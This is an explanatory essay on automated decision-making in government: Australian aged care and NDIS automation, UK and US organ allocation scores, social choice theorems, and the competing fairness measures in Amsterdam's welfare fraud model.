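A reasonable argument for binding rules is that two people who give the same answers get the same funding, whichever assessor visits them, and the government can predict the cost. But this consistency is fair only if the questions capture what matters. The tool combines 11 validated measures, and Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* warns that their errors compound. If each measure were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. Many of those errors would not change the funding level, but an assessor who notices one that does has no direct way to correct it. The ban on overrides also gives assessors a reason to adjust the answers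 until the tool produces the result they think is right, which would make the data less reliable.

By March 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his findings on 26 October. He called the department's implementation unreasonable and said a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he concluded the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules and might still do so.

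UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that Anderson also found the trials and consultations the government cited were of earlier versions of the tool. Evidence about one version is weak support for another with different decision rules. Some of the calculation rules became public only on 6 October, almost a year after the tool became mandatory. Anderson's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically accurate, so it doesn't show how often the tool is wrong. Social Mag describes one complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

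Anderson recommended changing the law so that assessors can override the tool. The Senate had already passed a bill to do this, introduced by the opposition's Anne Ruston, but the lower house had still not voted on it in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee again called for the change in late November.

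The government has offered narrower remedies than a general override. Ministers acknowledged that the assessments were not always right and promised an independent review in the first half of 2027. Under a procedure announced in July, assessors can refer results they think are wrong to the department. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that a review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. This would at least let a human review the hardest cases, but an older person who needs help now would have to wait for a second decision.

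### "Evaluative determinations" in disability insurance

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a law that lets the head of the agency that runs the scheme use computers for decisions. These include what the law calls "evaluative determinations", in which someone exercises a discretion, makes an evaluative judgement or forms a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. The Governor-General signed the law the next day (NDIS, 2026), and the automation powers took effect a week later.

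The government gives its reasons in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The agency handles over 660,000 claims a day, too many to process by hand, and already uses computers for many of them. The law gives this practice an express legal basis. It initially covers four sections of the scheme's main statute, three about payments and prices and one about grouping supports in a person's plan. The minister can add other sections by an instrument that Parliament can reject. The government is considering adding those that set the age and residence tests for joining the scheme.

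Before automating an evaluative determination, the agency head has to publish a procedure that works as a decision tree:

- if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, the answer is always yes;
- if circumstance E, F, G or H is present, the answer is always no;
- in any other case, a human decides.

In the government's example, the computer can approve a claim for a piece of equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's plan. This is a sensible way to handle routine cases, and it resembles what Hart's account would suggest, with software deciding the clear cases and officials the doubtful ones. The government's flow chart has no branch for a claim that meets both a "yes" and a "no" circumstance, whereas a Catala program would stop and report the conflict.

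The main safeguard is that each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to detect. But a circumstance can meet that condition without being a good reason for the decision. Annual income, the basis of Robodebt, is objective. A second condition addresses this problem more directly by requiring the agency head to be satisfied that the procedure is consistent with how a human could decide. Its value depends on the quality of the legal advice and on whether the agency head listens to it.

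Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, argue in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that the law goes too far. They know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allows computers to exercise discretion. If a benefit depends on whether someone's name is in a database of citizens, they say, a computer can check that, but if it depends on whether a person is "at risk of poverty", someone has to weigh the circumstances, and fixed categories will miss unusual ones. They would generally ban automating discretion unless it clearly benefits the person. Under that rule, a computer could approve the cheap equipment, but a refusal that called for judgement would go to a human.

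Brennan and colleagues also object to how mistakes would be corrected. Under the new power, only the agency head can replace a computer's decision with a better one, and cannot delegate that power to staff. The government presents this as accountability at the highest level, but Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck. With hundreds of thousands of claims a day, one person could probably examine only a tiny share of the disputed ones. Existing rights of review remain, but they help only people who know about them and have the energy to use them.

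If the agency fails to take reasonable steps to make sure the computer acts lawfully, the computer's decisions are not invalid for that reason alone. The government says payments would otherwise be uncertain for large numbers of people. Courts can still review the decisions, and a decision that breaks another part of the law can still be invalid. But the rule removes one of the agency's strongest incentives to check its software carefully.

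After criticism during the Senate's inquiry, the government agreed that the agency must publish each procedure at least seven days before making it. That leaves little time to test the procedure or persuade anyone to change it. The government's later amendments, listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), do not address automation. The amendments do require the agency to explain any debt and give the participant 28 days to respond before deciding whether to recover it. People with Disability Australia had asked Parliament to prohibit automated decisions altogether (*National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026).

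The law does not yet assign the planning of people's support to computers. In December 2025 the agency promised that trained staff would always approve plans, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. Brennan and colleagues doubt that this promise guarantees much. They describe plans for an assessment tool that would produce funding results staff could not amend. Staff could only request a new assessment with different inputs.

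### General limits on automation

Australia still regulates automated decisions mostly one statute at a time. Brennan and colleagues note that by 2024 it had 46 provisions letting computers make decisions under particular laws, and that many of these provisions lacked safeguards. Holmes had recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework, and the government agreed to do so in 2023. It held a consultation the following year. iTnews reports that in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework.

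Some disclosure rules have moved faster. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*. When the federal information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did.

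In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed agencies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, under certain conditions. The agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case, so it can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This constitutional limit rules out some machine-learning systems, but it would not by itself have ruled out Robodebt, whose averaging rule never changed and was easy to explain.

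Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score.

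On that reasoning, Article 22 would probably cover the Australian aged care tool if an EU country used it, because the human who conducts the interview cannot change the result. The country could still authorise the tool by statute, and the dispute would then be about whether a review after the decision is a suitable safeguard for someone who needs care immediately.

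## Scoring patients for donor livers and lungs

NHS Blood and Transplant, which distributes donor organs in the UK, has used an explicit utility function to allocate livers since March 2018. When a liver becomes available, its software estimates how many days of life each patient on the waiting list would gain from that liver, and the patient with the highest figure gets the first offer. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

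### The Transplant Benefit Score

The score is the difference between two predictions, both limited to the next five years, or 1,826 days:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The score is the sum of S₂(t) − S₁(t) over all days t from 1 to 1,826, where S₂(t) is the patient's chance of being alive on day t after receiving the liver and S₁(t) is the chance without a transplant. A patient certain to die tomorrow without the liver and certain to live five years with it would score almost 1,826.

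NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes how the chances are calculated from statistical models of past patients. Each model has a survival curve for a reference patient, such as a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease, and multiplies the risk of death up or down for each way a real patient differs from him. If the reference patient had an 80 per cent chance of surviving a year, someone at double the risk would have a chance of 0.8², or 64 per cent.

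Predicting survival without a transplant is the harder of the two predictions. The sickest patients tended to get livers first, so they dropped out of the waiting-list data just before many of them would have died. Unadjusted data would therefore make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians compensated by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the fixed rules within which the score is used. Super-urgent patients and several other groups come first. A patient must weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor and have a suitable blood group. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to centres, which choose the patient themselves. A random draw gives a liver a one-in-ten chance of going to a separate list for patients with "variant syndromes", whose illness can be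 unbearable without showing up as a high risk of death. On that list, the patient who has waited longest has priority.

The software calculates scores to five decimal places. A hundred-thousandth of a day is less than a second, and no survival model is anywhere near that accurate.

### How a five-year limit favours older patients

Researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, filling in the missing inputs with representative synthetic data. The median predictions, in days, were:

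| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

The median scores were 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger, which is not quite what subtracting the medians gives. By either calculation, the older group's predicted benefit was nearly twice as large, yet the two groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer without being ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients needed very severe disease to score that high.

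Survival with a transplant is almost the same in both columns, because most recipients live through most of the five years and the formula doesn't count survival after that. The score is therefore roughly 1,600 minus the number of days a patient would survive without a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need, although predicting the benefit after surgery was supposed to be its main advantage over the old system.

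A longer horizon could reverse the order. The older group leads by 624 days, so the younger group would overtake it by gaining more than 624 additional days after year five. The following example uses a 20-year limit and illustrative figures that do not come from patient data. Four in five recipients in each group are alive after five years. The older survivors then live another 7 years on average within the horizon, and the younger ones another 13. Without a transplant, no older patient survives past year five, while one in five younger patients does and lives another 5 years.

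| Days gained | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| First five years (published medians) | 1,336 | 712 |
| Years 5 to 20 (assumed) | 0.8 × 7 × 365 = 2,044 | (0.8 × 13 − 0.2 × 5) × 365 = 3,431 |
| Total | 3,380 | 4,143 |

The designers chose five years because they had data for that period. The public description, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says the scheme should increase the life-years gained from donated livers, which a reader would naturally take to include years after the fifth. Narayanan and colleagues report that a patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before launch.

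In 2023, the Financial Times investigated the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She learned by accident that the score existed. Her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal.

There is still a reasonable argument for the current ranking. The formula compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but a patient who can expect to live 861 days may well be offered another liver later, and is more likely to be than one who can expect to live 263 days. This argument is strongest if younger patients do get a later offer. It is weaker for those whose scores stay low until they are desperately ill, or who spend years too sick to work.

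### Cancer patients and the choice of a baseline

The first version also gave implausibly low scores to people with liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew wider attention to this fault. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the software used separate models for patients with and without cancer. If a doctor changed a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" and changed nothing else, the predicted survival without a transplant went up. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score.

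NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring committee had noticed the shortage of offers by 2019, and a working group tried to repair the models. It simulated 14 versions on 1,194 patient registrations and 559 donor livers from 2018–19. The results, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a companion to the methods paper, depended heavily on which past patients supplied the reference curve. Cancer patients made up 21 per cent of the list, but their share of first places ranged from 2 to 24 per cent. Four of the versions were:

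| Version | Deaths, or removals because patients got worse | Cancer patients' share of first places | Estimated life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the scheme then in force | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| 4, newer data, earliest year as baseline | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| 8, older data, latest years as baseline | 52 | 24% | 3,659 |
| 14, the group's choice | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

Version 4 had the most life-years of all 14 versions, but the group rejected it for giving too little priority to cancer patients. The version it chose had 245 fewer life-years. The members evidently cared about a fair share for each disease, which the official objective left out. Their judgement seems defensible, particularly as they had good reason to distrust the life-year estimates, but they made this judgement about fairness during a statistical update.

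The estimates were shaky because few patients remain on the list for more than two years. The group eventually built its reference curves from published research and other registries, and used doctors' opinions as a check. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020), an earlier attempt produced scores that matched clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for everyone else.

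The simulations had another weakness. Version 1 imitated the scheme in force that year and produced 49 deaths or removals, but the real number was 61.

New estimates took effect in October 2022. The working group had expected its preferred version to move more livers to older people, since cancer patients tend to be older. In the simulation, 63 per cent of registered patients in their sixties got a transplant, compared with 55 per cent in reality, while the share for people in their forties fell from 38 to 31 per cent. Correcting the unfairness to one group therefore risked leaving younger patients worse off.

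### Two changes to the software

On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes. An unintended and untested change to the liver software went live at the same time and altered how many patients appeared on the lists of named candidates. Staff removed the change eight days later, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

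The second change was deliberate. Whether a patient was in hospital had been a statistically significant predictor in the models for people without cancer. On 23 May 2023, after discussion in two committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set this factor to zero. The review gives no reason. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still lists inpatient status among the score's inputs without noting that it had stopped counting, although it marks another input as inactive. Anyone who tried to reproduce a score from this list could get it wrong.

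### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues, who include designers of the scheme, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after surgery did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups, so some of the livers redirected to older patients went to people who had previously been more likely to die waiting.

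The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, though the pandemic disrupted part of that period. National sharing of livers also began at the same time as the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the early improvement, because very sick patients in regions short of livers could now get them from elsewhere.

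Transplant doctors in Leeds and London defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the doctors argue that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers, and that an early transplant can go badly if the cancer returns. The reader adds that the older measures of severity are statistical formulas too. One of these is the MELD score, used in several European countries. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that MELD tracks the risk of dying on the waiting list but leaves out survival after the operation.

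### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. In a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for the calculation to be published and peer reviewed, and for quality of life to count. One patient, who received a transplant at 27, describes in the response having planned suicide after a couple of years on the list.

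The review's draft report largely met them, judging by *NLOS*, PSC Support's September 2025 reply. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need, with measures that could include quality of life. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted factor. Patients would get an appeals process immediately and a tool for calculating their own scores. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, welcomed this but complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

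Statisticians were studying the effects of the recommendations by November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The review was complete by December, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the three named critics of the cancer scores.

### Weighted goals for American lungs

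The United States scores lung patients on several goals at once. This approach dates to 2018, when the board of OPTN, the network that runs American organ allocation, decided to replace classes of patients with points (OPTN, 2024). Under the older system, a patient just outside a class boundary could rank below someone just inside it.

Lungs already had a score. From 2005 it was:

days expected in the first year after a transplant − 2 × days expected in the next year without one

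This resembles the British liver formula, with urgency counted twice. The Composite Allocation Score replaced it in March 2023 with a total out of 100:

| Goal | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant, over one year (fewer days, more points) | 25 |
| Survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having once donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 |
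| Immune system that rejects many donors | 5 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 |
| Cost and difficulty of transporting the lungs | 10 |

To choose the weights, OPTN's lung committee asked patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the goals in pairs and say how much more important one was than the other. The analytic hierarchy process, a standard procedure, turns such answers into percentages. The committee then looked at simulations of several sets of weights before choosing one.

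Equal weights can mislead because the two goals have the same maximum but count days differently. Suppose, for simplicity, that points rise in a straight line with days. One day less of expected survival on the list would then add 25/365, or 0.068 points, about five times the 25/1,826, or 0.014 points, added by one more day of expected survival after a transplant. On the same assumption, being under 18 would add as many points as having 292 fewer days of expected survival on the list.

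OPTN soon had to correct the points for blood type. Patients with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs are compatible with patients of every blood type. The old system had offered lungs to patients with the donor's blood type before patients with a different but compatible type. The new points did too little to replace that protection, and type O patients became less likely to get transplants. OPTN gave them more points from September 2023. The software had applied the published points correctly, and the error in the points became clear only from data on actual transplants.

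### Adding benefits, or favouring the worse off

Both scores combine the interests of many people into one ranking. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, give the general form: choose the permitted allocation with the highest W(u₁, …, uₙ), where uᵢ is the benefit to person i and W is the social welfare function. The utilitarian function is the plain sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

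If u means days alive in the next five years, giving a single liver to the patient with the highest score maximises this sum. The sum equals everyone's expected days without a transplant plus the recipient's score, and only the recipient's score depends on who gets the liver. This reasoning does not extend to a series of livers, where it may be better to save one for a patient who will be a closer match next week.

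A prioritarian function gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off:

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

Here f always rises, but by less and less. This helps older patients if the person closest to death counts as worse off, and younger patients if the person who has had the least life so far does.

Suppose one patient is 65 and another is 40, with the median predictions given earlier. Let u be total years of life by the end of the five-year period.

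| Rule | Liver to the older patient | Liver to the younger patient | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of years | 111.7 | 110.0 | older |
| Sum of square roots of years | 14.84 | 14.76 | older |
| Sum of −1,000/years | −38.0 | −37.8 | younger |

The second and third rules both favour people who have lived less, but only the third does so strongly enough to change the result. "Priority to the worse off" therefore becomes a specification only once someone chooses what u measures and how quickly f flattens.

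In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) observes that economists usually add up individual welfare. He criticises them for choosing this rule themselves instead of deriving it from what people want. Two famous theorems limit how such a rule could be derived.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few modest-looking conditions lead to a weighted sum. They concern choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities:

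- Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory, so each person ranks lotteries by the average of some utility uᵢ.
- Society's preferences follow the same theory, with a utility W.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

for some fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ and b. By the third condition, W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. By the first two, a coin toss between two options has a utility exactly halfway between theirs, for each person and for society. A function that depends only on the list and always respects such mixtures has to be a weighted sum plus a constant. If society must also side with any option that some people prefer and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

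The theorem poses a problem for prioritarians. Suppose option A gives two people 5 units each, and option B tosses a coin to give one of them 10.2 and the other nothing. Each expects 5.1 from B, so both prefer it. A planner who ranks options by the expected sum of the square roots of each person's units gets 4.47 for A and 3.19 for B, and so chooses A against both their preferences. Prioritarians can answer that B is certain to leave someone with nothing and that the planner should care about that person, but they then have to accept acting against everyone's own preference.

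Peter Diamond, another economist, objected to the second condition in 1967. If two people have an equal claim to one organ, many of us would think it fairer to toss a coin than to hand the organ to one of them. Under expected utility theory, the toss cannot be better, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either. The British scheme's random draw for variant syndromes is also hard to explain as maximising a sum, because that never needs a lottery except to break a tie.

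Harsanyi's theorem does not require equal weights, and setting the weights requires some way to compare one person's utility with another's. It also does not show that days of life are the right measure of utility. The five-year score fails Harsanyi's conditions for most real patients. Almost everyone would prefer a treatment that adds ten years of life after the five-year mark to an otherwise identical one that adds one day before it, but the score favours the extra day.

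### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem starts from less information, because each person ranks the options without reporting how strongly they feel. For example, a committee might have to rank three goals. A surgeon puts urgency first, then survival, then access for children. A patient prefers survival, then access, then urgency, and a parent prefers access, then urgency, then survival. Majority voting then produces a cycle in which urgency beats survival, survival beats access, and access beats urgency, each by two votes to one.

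Arrow showed that the trouble is general. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking and also meet these three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

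Arrow's theorem leaves several ways to make fair group decisions, each with a drawback. If the question is a single number, such as the horizon, and every member likes values less the further they are from a personal favourite, majority voting works and the median favourite wins. The drawback is that Arrow requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, and majority voting can fail when members' preferences don't follow this pattern.

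Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. The liver score does this by assuming that a day of life counts the same for everybody. The American exercise also went beyond rankings by asking people how much more important one goal was than another. But averaging their answers assumes that "twice as important" means the same to a surgeon as to a parent, and the exercise could not test that assumption.

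### From the formula to the list

A proof could certify that the software that produces the list meets a specification. For any liver, the specification could require that the list includes every eligible patient exactly once and nobody else, that the scores follow the published formula to a stated accuracy, and that the list runs from the highest score to the lowest. Proving the first requirement again after each change would have prevented the liver software from going into service with the wrong number of candidates, as it did in September 2019. The records already provide a good check on the random draw, since 491 of 4,910 livers went to the variant syndrome list, exactly the intended tenth.

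Formal methods could also have found the cancer fault earlier. The property "adding a cancer diagnosis never increases predicted survival without a transplant" is an exact statement about two formulas, so a solver could have searched for a patient for whom it is false. A doctor would first have had to approve the property, since a statement that sounds like common sense may have real exceptions.

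The same proof would hold for a five-year or 20-year horizon, and whether children got 20 points or none. Whether those figures are right is partly a moral question that neither Harsanyi nor Arrow answers. Whether the survival models are accurate is a factual question, but it is almost as hard. Doctors would have to withhold a liver to learn how long its recipient would have lived without it, so half of every recipient's score is a prediction that nobody can check for that patient.

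## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and conflicting fairness rules

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for investigation. An investigator can usually find out whether an application contains an error, so the city could measure how often the model was wrong, and for which applicants, at least among those it investigated. Liver allocation can't be checked this way, because nobody can find out how long a recipient would have lived without the transplant.

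Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025. The city gave them the code and several versions of the model. Data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The findings are still unusually good evidence. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few deployed government systems have had any independent evaluation.

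### Why the city tried, and who objected

The Dutch national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, many of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2020, a court had struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it breached the right to privacy. But van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, point out that the ruling was limited to the circumstances of that case. It did not settle whether a city could build a better system.

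Amsterdam's officials thought the existing process for checking welfare applications was bad enough to justify trying a model. Caseworkers screened every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review article. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

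The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In response to its criticism, the city used fewer inputs and left out age. The council still called for the project to end in March 2022, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, published on the city's research platform, Open Research Amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention its call to stop.

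### How the model chose applications

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, income, housing situation, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers excluded gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each input added to a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

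Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model, describes three steps that followed a high score. One enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision. A high score therefore did not lead to an automatic refusal, but an applicant who had done nothing wrong could still face an investigation and a delayed payment.

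### Four measures of bias

Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for the city's original model. In each case the rule is that the figure should be the same for both groups:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
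| False positive rate: share of applicants without errors who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted the harm from needless investigations to fall equally on each group. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too much on the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share is also more practical to calculate, because it requires checking only the people the model flagged. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others had made no errors.

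This was a decision about whose interests count, but the Pulitzer Center reports that members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, thought questions such as "What is bias?" belonged in politics.

### Why the measures conflict

In a given group of applicants, the base rate, p, is the share whose applications contain errors. Precision (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. The miss rate (FNR) is the share of applications with errors that the model fails to flag. These three values determine the false positive rate (FPR).

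In a group of N people, pN have errors and the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without errors gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose that two groups have the same precision, 0.6, and the same miss rate, 0.3, but different base rates:

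| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Base rate | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Applicants with errors | 600 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags | 420 | 840 |
| Wrong flags | 280 | 560 |
| Applicants without errors | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Flagged applicants are equally likely to have made an error in either group, and the model finds the same share of errors in both. But an applicant who has done nothing wrong is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A.

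Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), during a dispute over a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. If two groups have different base rates, a classifier with equal precision in both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal miss rates. For a classifier that catches at least some errors, the only exception is when it makes no wrong flags, as with perfect prediction.

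Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, a score of 0.3 means that 30 per cent of the people who receive it have errors, and likewise for every other score.
- People without errors have the same average score in both groups.
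- People with errors have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without errors, and y the average score of its members with them. By the first condition, the group's average score equals its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the scores are always right.

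Amsterdam's measure conflicts with the others in the same way. If the city had wrongly flagged 280 people in each group of 3,000, the false positive shares would be equal, but the false positive rates would be 11.7 per cent in group A and 15.6 per cent in group B, because group B has fewer error-free people. The published figures imply that about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating, so neither exception applied.

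These theorems concern exact equality, which a city may not need. If two groups have base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, a model with the same precision and miss rate for both can have false positive rates of 0.12 and 0.16, a gap that many officials would accept. Andrew Bell and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that many models can satisfy the rules together if small differences are allowed, and they found such models on real datasets. But Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that meeting their conditions almost exactly requires almost equal base rates or almost perfect prediction.

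A city can also give up one of the rules. The model could have a precision of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups if it missed 40 per cent of errors in group A and 77.5 per cent in group B. An official who mainly wants to avoid needless investigations might think that fair, but one who wants to prevent debts would not, because more people in group B would be overpaid and later have to repay the money.

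The theorems rule out closing every gap exactly, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore went further than the theorems when it wrote that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

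The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' mistakes fell more often on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern, but the model was more biased overall.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data held 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. In the standard form of this method, each case gets a weight that makes the label equally common in both groups:

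| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to use an input merely because it is associated with nationality. On the city's test data, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed closer review.

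However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Parents caring for children full-time were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased that difference. The city had not looked at parenthood in its own bias analysis.

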